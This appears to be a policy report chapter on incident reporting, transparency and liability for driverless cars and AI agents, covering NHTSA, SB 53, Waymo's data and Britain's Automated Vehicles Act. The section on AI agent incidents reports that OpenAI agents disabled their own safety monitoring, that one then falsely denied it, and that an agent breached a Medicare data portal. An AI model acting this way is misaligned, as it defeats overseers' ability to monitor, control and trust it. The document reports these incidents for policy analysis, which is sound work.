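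In 2026 NHTSA rejected proposals for independent verification of crash reports because checking them first would delay the warning. That is a good reason to accept the first report unchecked, but the agency can still check it afterwards. It already compares reports with police records, news stories and complaints. For any crash that injures a pedestrian, it could also require the complete video from before the impact until the vehicle's final stop. Such a rule would have made the omission in the Cruise case much harder.

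The consent order that followed Cruise's violation also required the company to tell NHTSA how many vehicles it was running and how many miles they drove. NHTSA has declined to ask other companies for this information.

### Incidents involving AI agents

No American or EU law requires companies to report incidents with AI agents as broadly as the Standing General Order does for cars. California's SB 53 comes closest for the developers of the most powerful models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to inform a suitable authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

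1. someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

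SB 53 sets a very high threshold for reporting. It defines catastrophic risk by reference to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. If an agent deletes a small firm's accounts or enters a hospital's records without permission, and nobody is hurt, the developer probably does not have to report it. The public will also see little of what developers do report, because the law exempts the reports from public records requests and provides only for anonymised annual summaries from 2027. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

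The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The EU approach suits agents better than SB 53 does, because a breach can be reportable without a death or injury, but it does not bind a start-up that builds an agent on someone else's model.

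Much of what the public knows about agent incidents comes from companies that choose to disclose them. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). This is more than SB 53 appears to require, and other developers can learn from the cases. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and outsiders cannot tell how many others there were or how many tasks its agents completed without trouble, so the rate of misbehavior could be high or very low. A competitor that publishes no cases may have had more of them than OpenAI.

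An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". California's SB 53 would probably not have required a report, since the known effects fall well short of its thresholds. A report to California would also not necessarily have reached the Australian government.

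Data breach laws generally require the organisation that held the data to give notice of a breach, but it can do so only if it knows about the breach. When an agent enters someone else's system, its developer may be the only party with a log of what happened. A reporting rule for agents should therefore require the developer to tell both the affected organisation and a regulator. This requirement is less necessary for robotaxis, because the owner of a damaged car can usually see the damage.

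A reporting rule would also need a trigger as easy to recognise as a physical impact. Candidates include an agent entering a system without permission, deleting data that it cannot restore, or switching off monitoring. Engineers can look for each of these in a log without first deciding whether the agent was at fault or how much harm it did. "Misbehaviour" would be too vague a trigger, and a list of catastrophes would leave out nearly all incidents.

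The deadline would still depend on when the developer finds out, and the agent may be an unreliable source. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. A developer that relied on that agent's account would not have known about the incident. As with Ford's cars, a duty to report has to come with a duty to monitor, and the monitoring has to use records that the agent cannot alter.

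## What outsiders can inspect

Companies write their own incident reports, so outsiders need other sources to check them against, such as mileage figures, a public register or the software itself. These sources provide different information. A researcher who downloads an AI model can test it for months without learning what data its developer used to train it. An entry in a public register explains what a program is for but doesn't give readers a copy to run.

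| What outsiders get | What they can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A public register | That a system exists, what it is for and who is responsible | How it behaves; any system that nobody registered |
| Published data, such as crashes and miles | Rates, trends and the company's arithmetic | The raw recordings; events the company left out |
| Permission to test | How the system responds to inputs the tester chooses | How it reached the response; whether customers get the same version |
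| Model weights | Behaviour under any test, and the model's internal workings | The training data; the filters and instructions in the developer's own service |
| Source code | The rules that engineers wrote | What the model learned in training; whether the company runs the same code |
| Training data | Missing groups, personal information, leaked test questions | How training turned the data into behaviour |

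A company can be open about one part of a system and closed about another. Staufer, Feng and colleagues found in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that 23 of 30 prominent AI agents were fully closed products. The developers of the other seven, which include OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, published the software that connects the model to its tools. Outsiders can read the code that makes such an agent ask for approval before it runs a command, but they cannot tell from it why the model proposed the command.

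### Public registers

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form on which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use, including the data each tool needs and how staff act on its output. The government publishes the completed records in an online register. In February 2024 it announced that the standard would be compulsory for central government departments. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly. According to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, the register held only 33 records in January 2025.

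A gap in a register is hard to interpret. If a claimant suspects that software flagged his benefit claim but finds no record of such a tool, the department may not use one, may not have recorded it yet, or may be relying on an exemption. Procurement notices offer a partial check, since a department that has bought a fraud-detection program should normally list it in the register.

The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems. Providers will have to register most of the systems listed in Annex III before selling them, and public authorities will have to register their use of such systems. In practice these duties begin in December 2027, and until then the database cannot show which high-risk systems are on the market.

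Even a complete EU database will leave a lot out. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot read, systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers, and driverless cars are not covered. Private companies that only use a system do not have to register, so a refused loan applicant could look up a scoring program but could not find out from the database whether her bank uses it.

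### Senator Markey's inquiry

Crash reports and registers reveal little about how much driverless cars depend on people. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked how often remote staff intervene, where they work, what qualifications they have, how long signals take to reach them and how the companies secure the connection. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often staff intervene.

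Most of them did disclose something about delays. The table gives one-way figures in milliseconds, as the senator's office published them.

| Company | Average delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Withheld | Withheld |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Motional | 300 from the vehicle, 80 back to it | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 | Not published |
| Tesla | Withheld | Withheld |
| Waymo | 150 within the US, 250 overseas | Not published |
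| Zoox | Not published | 333 |

At 50 km/h a car travels 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, so with that delay an overseas agent would see the street as it was when the car was 3.5 metres further back. The delay matters less because remote staff generally answer questions and do not steer. A car can often stop while it waits, and a person takes far longer than 250 milliseconds to read a question and decide. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. The delay matters more at Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), and Tesla gave no figure for its delay.

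Half of Waymo's remote assistance workforce is overseas, and Waymo told a Senate hearing in February that it had staff in the Philippines. None of the other six companies uses overseas staff. Waymo requires its overseas agents to hold a local driving licence but not an American one, which Markey's office calls an unprecedented safety risk because traffic rules differ between countries. Knowledge of American rules matters, but agents in America can also give wrong answers, as one in Michigan did about the school bus in Austin.

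Waymo and May Mobility called how often their vehicles receive remote assistance "confidential business information", and Tesla didn't answer the question, according to TechDaily's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage*. All seven companies also told Markey that their systems can drive safely without help and would ignore dangerous advice, though Waymo's assurance is hard to reconcile with the school-bus case.

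How often a company's cars ask for help has commercial value, because a competitor could use it to estimate the company's labour costs, though not to copy its software. A better argument against publishing the frequency is that people could easily misread it. A car that asks for help at every double-parked lorry may be safer than one that guesses, and a company judged on frequency alone would have a reason to make its cars guess. It would be more useful to publish the number of requests per 1,000 miles, using the same definition for every company, and the share of answers that were wrong.

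On the day the findings came out, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) urged NHTSA in a letter to investigate remote assistance. In July Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill with a different purpose, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. Supporters say it would set national standards to stop driverless cars from impeding emergency services, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

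### What Waymo publishes

Waymo is much more open about its crashes. The latest data on its safety page covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

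Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and estimates that human drivers have 3.77. From these two rates, a reader can calculate that Waymo's is about 82% lower.

- Waymo: 0.67 × 271.3 = 182 crashes
- Human drivers: 3.77 × 271.3 = 1,023 crashes

The difference is 841 crashes, as Waymo reports, and 841 is 82% of 1,023.

Waymo's downloadable files allow a more thorough check. They contain the miles driven in each city and how those miles are distributed across small areas, the comparison with human drivers, and a list of crashes with their federal report numbers. A researcher can look up each crash in NHTSA's files, see which ones Waymo left out and judge its reasons. For example, Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data on human drivers do not count untouched vehicles either. It also keeps old versions of the files and publishes corrections. In January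 2025 it disclosed that it had incorrectly filled in a column on injury crashes in an earlier file (Waymo, 2025).

Outsiders cannot check the mileage in the same way, because it comes from Waymo's own records. But if Waymo had driven 10% fewer miles than it reported, it would still have had 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage more than fivefold to erase the difference.

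Several other questions are out of reach for outsiders:

- Waymo pools all its software versions, so nobody else can calculate whether an update made the cars safer.
- It leaves out freeways and gives no separate rate for deaths, because it has not driven enough miles for a reliable comparison.
- It does not say who was at fault.
- It uses its cars' sensor data to estimate how violent each collision was, but the downloads do not include the recordings.

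Totals can also be hard to match to a particular period. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance pricing, estimated Waymo's mileage for the period covered by the crash data by interpolating between published milestones. The estimate was about 116 million miles in four cities, with a range of 100 to 130 million. Across that range, the rate varies from 4.8 to 6.3 reported crashes per million miles.

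Waymo bases its methods on peer-reviewed research, including the study of 56.7 million miles that the British government cites. That study divided crashes into 11 types, and eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that it found a 96% reduction in crashes at intersections. Peer reviewers can judge whether a method is sound and whether the conclusions follow, but they do not normally audit a company's vehicle logs.

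The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, published its own analysis in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study compared federal reports on driverless cars with police records of human drivers' crashes, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports that the study covered nearly 50 million miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes.

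The reduction in injury crashes that IIHS found is very close to Waymo's own figure. But IIHS used Waymo's published mileage and crash reports Waymo had written, so the agreement supports Waymo's analysis more than the accuracy of its data.

### Studying companies that publish no mileage

IIHS could not estimate other robotaxi companies' crash rates in this way. Waymo is the only major operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). IIHS also had to discard about a quarter of the reported crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or were not crashes. California collects quarterly filings on robotaxi passenger services, but the published versions may omit entire tables while officials review confidentiality claims, according to Platform Aeronaut, which tracks the filings.

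Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, which does not require mileage data. The share of driverless crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the driverless share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. The method can include every company that files federal reports, but it cannot show whether driverless cars crash more or less often, because two fleets with very different crash rates could have the same mix of crash types.

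Jang also found that companies fill in the federal form differently. When no one was in the driver's seat, Waymo entered "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who searched only for "None" in the reports from 2021 to 2024 would find 455 Waymo crashes and one from all the other companies combined.

The written accounts are even less reliable. Jang had a language model classify crashes from these accounts alone and compared the results with the form's other fields. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified this in only seven. In 237 of the 512 crashes where the form named a police agency, the account did not mention the police and the model classified the crash as too minor to report to them. The companies wrote the accounts, so anyone who reads only those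 is likely to make similar mistakes.

### What open weights show

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can run the model on their own computers as often as they like, without asking permission. They can also examine the model's internal calculations and repeat each other's tests on the same version. But a researcher who tests a model through an ordinary online account depends on a company that can change the model or close the account.

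Outsiders cannot tell from a model's weights how the developer trained it. Suppose a tester downloads a model and it answers 90% of the questions in a medical exam correctly. If the questions were in its training data, it may have memorised the answers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it assessed adequately disclosed how far their training data overlapped with their tests.

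Weights also do not show how the developer deploys the model in its own service. It may add standing instructions, filters and monitoring, or run a compressed version that gives slightly different answers. Test results from the downloaded model may therefore not apply to the developer's chatbot. The weights alone would reveal even less about a driverless car, because its behaviour also depends on its sensors, maps and braking system.

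### The dispute over "open source"

Many developers describe models with published weights as open source. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the most widely used definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must provide the weights, the code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but does not have to publish all of the data.

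Some critics consider this definition too weak. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to study and change their software, argues that the training data should be free as well. Without the data, a hospital would have to rely on the developer's description to judge whether a diagnostic model was trained on data from enough older patients. The Open Source Initiative replies that developers cannot lawfully share some data, such as medical records, and that requiring all training data would exclude many useful systems.

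Meta objected to the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, arguing that no single definition exists. It has called its Llama models open source, although their licence requires the largest companies to ask for permission and prohibits certain uses. Because of these restrictions, the models don't meet the Initiative's definition, regardless of what Meta discloses about their training.

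The open-source label has legal consequences in the EU. The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. To qualify, providers must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. They don't have to publish the training data, but they must publish a summary of it, as other providers of general-purpose models do.

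The Free Software Foundation's standard is better for investigating a model's origins. Published weights are enough for testing what a model does, but a model released with only its weights is more accurately called "open weights".

### Two indexes of openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI developers disclose. The latest edition, from 2025, scores companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model itself and 36 cover its distribution and use. The researchers asked companies to submit reports and gathered the information themselves for six that did not. They then let companies respond to the scores.

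Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI developers on how much they disclose. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. In 2025, IBM received 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney received 14 each. The five developers with open weights scored higher on average than the eight without, but three of the five, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, finished in the bottom half. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

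The fall in 2025 partly reflects a harder test, since the researchers replaced many indicators and demanded more detail for others. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

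The total score is also a rough measure. A company can earn as much credit for publishing its terms of use as for naming its main sources of training data, although outsiders learn far less about the model from the terms.

The AI Agent Index covers products that act on a user's behalf. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 items of information about each of 30 agents, using public sources up to the end of 2025, and gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries. They did not test the agents. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries, or 17%. For the eight items on safety and evaluation, they found no information for 135 of 240 entries, or 56%.

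Only four agents had safety documents about the agent itself. For most of the others, any published evaluation concerned the underlying model. Such an evaluation might show that a model refuses to write malicious software, but not whether an agent built on it asks before deleting a customer's files. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from any safety tests of their own. They may have run tests, but customers have no way to find out.

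People who never chose to use an agent may find it hard to recognise one. Six of the 30 agents presented themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its requests, which lets a website confirm where they came from.

The first AI Agent Index and its 2025 edition both found little public information about safety. The first covered 67 systems, according to the Center for AI Policy's *New Analysis of AI Agents Highlights a Serious Lack of Safety Oversight* (2025). The 2025 edition used stricter criteria and studied fewer systems in more depth, so differences between the two editions' figures do not show a trend.

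### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Companies have the best case for keeping source code, model weights and data preparation methods secret, because competitors could use them to copy the work. The case is much weaker for results such as crash rates, which don't show a competitor how to build a driverless car. Waymo has published its mileage while expanding its service, which suggests that publishing it does little commercial damage, though a company with good results has less to lose by disclosing them.

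Security is a stronger reason to withhold some technical details. A description of how remote staff connect to cars could help someone break into the connection. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. But secrecy also prevents well-meaning outsiders from finding faults. A company can reduce this problem by inviting people to report vulnerabilities privately, as the developers of 18 of the 30 agents did.

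Publishing even simple crash data can compromise privacy. Waymo's files give the day and location of each crash, while NHTSA removes the day. Knowing the day and location helps researchers match a crash to a police report, but it could also help a neighbour or an employer work out who was hurt. Training data that contain private messages or medical records raise a similar problem on a much larger scale.

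Publishing totals protects individuals and lets outsiders calculate crash rates, but they need the detailed records to investigate a particular crash.

### Confidential access for auditors

A middle course is to let vetted outsiders see confidential material and publish their conclusions. The EU's Digital Services Act uses this approach for the largest online platforms. Researchers apply to a national authority and show that they are independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data. The authority can then require the platform to give them access. The platform may ask for changes to the request if granting access would expose trade secrets or create a serious security risk. The researchers must publish their results free of charge.

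Information disclosed privately does not always become public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly lead AI developers to disclose information privately. Waymo says an independent audit found its remote assistance consistent with industry best practice. The audit is better evidence than Waymo's word alone, but the public still does not know how often remote staff help its cars.

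The value of an audit depends on who sets its terms. If the company chooses the auditor, decides which records to show and can block publication, it can keep the most important finding secret. A regulator could instead choose the auditor, charge the company for the work and specify in advance what the auditor will publish. For remote assistance, the auditor could count requests in each company's logs using the same definition, check a random sample of the answers against the recordings, and publish the error rate. The recordings, staffing plans and technical details of the connection could stay confidential.

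## Who has to answer for the system

If an audit finds that a driverless car passed a school bus because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer, someone still has to decide whether to hold responsible the worker, her employer, or the company whose software acted on what she said. When no person made the decision, the blame may fall on nobody or on whoever was nearest. Britain addresses this by naming a responsible company before the car drives itself, while the EU relies more on making manufacturers pay for defective products. Neither approach fits AI agents well.

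### When nobody seems to be to blame

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines break the usual link between control and responsibility. People normally hold someone responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and was free to act differently. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual is the basis for deciding who had control. An operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the result, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something the manual doesn't describe. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is at fault unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is.

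A machine that keeps learning after it is sold fits neither case. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping, then runs into a child and injures him. The parents did not choose the gallop, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. The design was not necessarily bad either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold people responsible for actions they could not control, and that society will not give up such machines, so it has to deal with the resulting gap in responsibility.

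The best reply is that the manufacturer chose to sell a robot that could change its gait around small children, and that it could have limited the robot's speed. These choices matter more than whether it controlled the gallop. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a machine without proper warnings, but calls this a different point. For a regulator it is the main point, because people choose how to test a product, what limits to set and whether to release it.

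Matthias also rejects statistical predictions, because knowing that 97% of lifts work well does not guarantee that a particular lift will. This is a fair objection to blaming someone for a single failure. But an insurer can set a premium from such a figure, and the law has long made people pay for harm that was not their fault. An employer, for example, usually has to pay when an employee drives a company van carelessly. The remaining gap is mostly about blame. There may be injuries for which nobody deserves resentment, although somebody should still pay and explain. The gap is narrower for driverless cars, because they generally do not learn on the road. Engineers retrain the software, and the company decides whether to release each new version.

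### When the nearest person takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, described the danger that a person with little control over an automated system will absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the technology's reputation. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so they judged it by the level in a tank that stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline.

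Certification can have the same effect. Elish notes that an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If it hands over an aircraft in trouble on time and the pilots fail to save it, only the pilots count as having failed. Yet people are bad at suddenly taking over from a machine they have been watching for hours, and pilots' flying skills decline when they rarely use them.

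In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The software had misclassified her, and the Volvo's own automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software drove. When Elish wrote, the safety driver was facing possible charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Sometimes, though, the nearest person deserves much of the blame. The NTSB found that the Uber driver had been looking at her phone when her job was to watch the road. Elish accepts that operators make mistakes and that they are not always blamed. In the 1980s, for example, the press blamed the computer after the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses. Elish's argument is about public perceptions, particularly in America, and she leaves legal liability aside. A court can divide responsibility,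 as the jury did between the driver and Tesla in *Benavides*. But it can do this only if someone brings the company into the case, and Elish points out that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights.

### Three parties in British law

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* tries to settle most of this before any accident. The relevant part is not yet in force.

The authorised self-driving entity (ASDE) has general responsibility for ensuring that the car can still drive itself safely and legally. It must be competent, of good repute and in good financial standing. The Department for Transport wants it to have enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life and to pay any penalties and redress. Without this condition, a start-up could sell its cars, go bankrupt and leave nobody to correct a dangerous fault. An authorisation takes effect only once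 it is in a public register, which must name the ASDE, so an injured pedestrian can look up the company, much as the British robot principles proposed.

The no-user-in-charge operator is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems on journeys without a responsible person on board. According to the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, its tasks include keeping the vehicle roadworthy and responding to breakdowns. It remains responsible even if it hires another firm to do the work. The Department for Transport also thinks that remote assistance should not be safety-critical, and that the driving system should make the final decision about how the vehicle drives. If a vehicle wrongly passed a school bus because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer, the operator would be responsible for the worker, but the ASDE would still be responsible for the software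 that relied on the answer.

The user in charge is the person in the driving seat of a car that can drive itself for part of a journey. While the system is driving, she may look away from the road and use the car's built-in screen, but she must be awake, sober, licensed and able to take over. She is not criminally liable for the way the car drives, for instance if it runs a red light. This immunity does not apply if:

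- the car has properly asked her to take over and the time allowed has run out;
- she has left the car where it should not be parked;
- the car uses a toll road and nobody pays;
- she has tampered with the car, or knows that someone else has, so that it drives itself outside its authorised conditions.

The first exception could create a new crumple zone if the car gave her too little time to prepare. The Act requires the period to be long enough for this but does not specify a minimum. An existing UN rule on automated lane keeping requires at least 10 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 278 metres. The car must also deal safely with a user who does not respond. If it fails to do so, she keeps her immunity for any offence that results.

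Another rule deals with the problem Elish found in aviation. The user in charge is still immune if the car hands over control in a situation where even a careful and competent driver could not avoid committing an offence. But the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* places a burden of proof on anyone who relies on this immunity in criminal proceedings, so the user may need the car's records for their defence.

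### The regulator's powers

The Act gives these powers to the Secretary of State for Transport, although agencies will exercise most of them.

| Power | What it allows | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Information notice | Demanding documents or data by a set date | Investigations into breaches, traffic infractions or safety |
| Interview notice | Requiring the company to produce a person to answer questions | The same investigations |
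| Compliance notice | Ordering steps that make a repeat less likely | The company breaks a requirement, or its car commits a traffic infraction |
| Redress notice | Ordering the company to put right or pay for harm, including inconvenience and annoyance | The same events, if they affect road users |
| Monetary penalty notice | Imposing a fine, which can grow daily while a breach continues | The same events, or the company ignores a notice |
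| Variation, suspension or withdrawal | Restricting or ending the car's authorisation to drive itself | A breach, an infraction or a failure to meet the self-driving test; suspicion is enough for a temporary suspension during an inquiry |

A car commits a traffic infraction if it does something that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, if a human were driving. Under the Act, officials must assume that they can prove nothing about this imaginary driver's state of mind. They therefore do not need to find anyone who intended the infraction or was reckless about it, which avoids much of Matthias's difficulty.

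The interview power covers anyone who does or has done paid work for the company, even if they have no other connection with Britain. The regulator could ask to question a remote worker in Manila by video. Prosecutors generally cannot use her answers against her, but they can if they charge her with lying.

If an infraction resulted wholly from the operator's breach of its licence rules, the regulator cannot use it to issue a compliance, redress or penalty notice to the ASDE. That is fair if the operator sent out a car with bald tyres. But companies will argue about the word "wholly" in cases like the school-bus example, where the worker and the software both contributed.

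The Department for Transport expects officials to begin with advice and warnings, then choose a sanction based on the severity and cause of the incident and the company's record. The effect on future driving is a better test of this approach than how lenient it may look beside the criminal penalties that human drivers usually face. A compliance notice can correct a fault in every car that runs the software, while a fine for one motorist changes at most that person's behaviour.

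Ministers have not yet set the maximum penalty. One model is the gas industry's limit of 10% of turnover, and another is the data protection limit of £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of £20 million in Britain and £10 billion worldwide, 4% of British turnover is £800,000, while 4% of worldwide turnover is £400 million.

A weakness of the scheme is that one agency may have to judge its own work. The Vehicle Certification Agency will approve and authorise vehicles, and the department expects it to share responsibility for regulating them in use. This makes the independence of the incident inspectors more important.

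### Lying about safety

A company commits an offence if it gives the Secretary of State false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fails to provide such information when required. Information is relevant to safety if it would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the car is likely to travel. The company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Anyone who destroys or alters such information to keep it from the regulator also commits an offence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

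The maximum prison sentence rises to 14 years if someone dies or is seriously injured and the incident is closely linked to the missing information. Suppose a company learns in testing that its car sometimes drags a person it has knocked down, and leaves this out of a required report. The full report would have shown a higher risk of that kind of incident. If one of its cars later drags and seriously injures a pedestrian, the company has committed the aggravated offence. If the car instead injures someone by running a red light, the company has not committed that offence, because the missing information concerned a different risk. The company also has a defence if the missing information no longer had a significant effect on the risk, perhaps because engineers had already corrected the fault.

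A company cannot go to prison, so the Act also makes individuals liable. The regulations can require each company to nominate a person responsible for its safety information. If the company commits the basic offence, that person commits it too unless they took all reasonable precautions. A senior manager is also guilty if they consented to the offence or connived in it. The aggravated offence appears to apply to both people as well, since each would have committed the basic one.

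The nominated person could be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent, for example if they are a junior compliance officer who signs reports that engineers have written. The defence of reasonable precautions offers some protection, and the person must consent to being nominated. It would help more if ministers required companies to nominate someone with the authority to delay a release.

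All these offences concern information. A company that truthfully reports a dangerous fault does not commit them, even if the fault later kills someone. The regulator has to act on the report, and any prosecution for the death would depend on other laws, such as corporate manslaughter law.

### A collision in Leeds

A hypothetical collision shows how the parties and powers relate to each other. A privately owned car driving itself through Leeds turns across a cycle lane and hits a cyclist. She breaks her collarbone, and her lost earnings and other costs come to £40,000.

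1. She claims from the car's insurer under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. She has to show that the car caused the collision while driving itself. She does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective.
2. The insurer checks the car's records to find out whether the system was on.
3. The insurer pays her. If she was riding without lights and a court held her one-quarter responsible, she would receive £30,000.
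4. The insurer tries to recover the £30,000 from whoever was at fault. It can sue the manufacturer for negligence or under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, and may claim a share from another driver's insurer if, for instance, a van had forced the car to turn.
5. Separately, the regulator looks into the collision. If the car committed a traffic infraction, it can order the ASDE to correct the software.

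The record of who was driving also matters to the car's owner. If he was driving and caused the collision, his insurer would still compensate the cyclist, but he would have to pay the excess, might lose his no-claims discount and usually could not claim for his own injuries. If the system was driving, the insurer may have to compensate him too.

The arrangement is good for the cyclist, because she can get her money without understanding the software. It leaves the hardest questions to the insurer, which has more money and expertise. But the insurer has to prove that the manufacturer was negligent or the car defective, which the cyclist did not have to do. If the data are poor or experts cost more than £30,000, it may not try. The insurer then passes the loss on through premiums, and the manufacturer suffers only if its cars become noticeably more expensive to insure.

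The regulator can act sooner, but a suspension, the most severe sanction, would take away a feature that thousands of private car owners had paid for, although they had done nothing wrong. For a fault involving cycle lanes, it would often make more sense to vary the authorisation so that the cars could not drive themselves on roads with cycle lanes.

### Product liability in the EU

The EU has no direct equivalent of the ASDE. An injured cyclist in Lyon or Munich can usually claim from the vehicle's insurer, but national law determines when the owner or driver is liable. The EU's common rules deal with the manufacturer.

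The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024 to replace the one from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Cars of a model already on sale could therefore come under different rules depending on when the manufacturer supplied each one. If a country is late, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

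Liability does not depend on fault, but the injured person has to prove the damage, a defect in the product, and a causal link between them. The directive makes proving these easier in three main ways.

Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs in a car or on a remote server, except for free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that an update under its control introduces after the sale. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes, which would include the manufacturer of Matthias's robot dog.

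Second, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the injured person has presented enough to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

Third, the court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as required. In a case like *Benavides*, a manufacturer that wrongly denied having the crash data would risk having to prove that its product was not defective. A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the injured person shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

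The presumption for complex cases might help the cyclist. Her expert can show that the car did not slow down, although she was visible for four seconds, but cannot explain why because a single neural network does all the driving. If the court found a defect likely, it could presume one. The manufacturer, which knows the software best, would then have to provide a better explanation.

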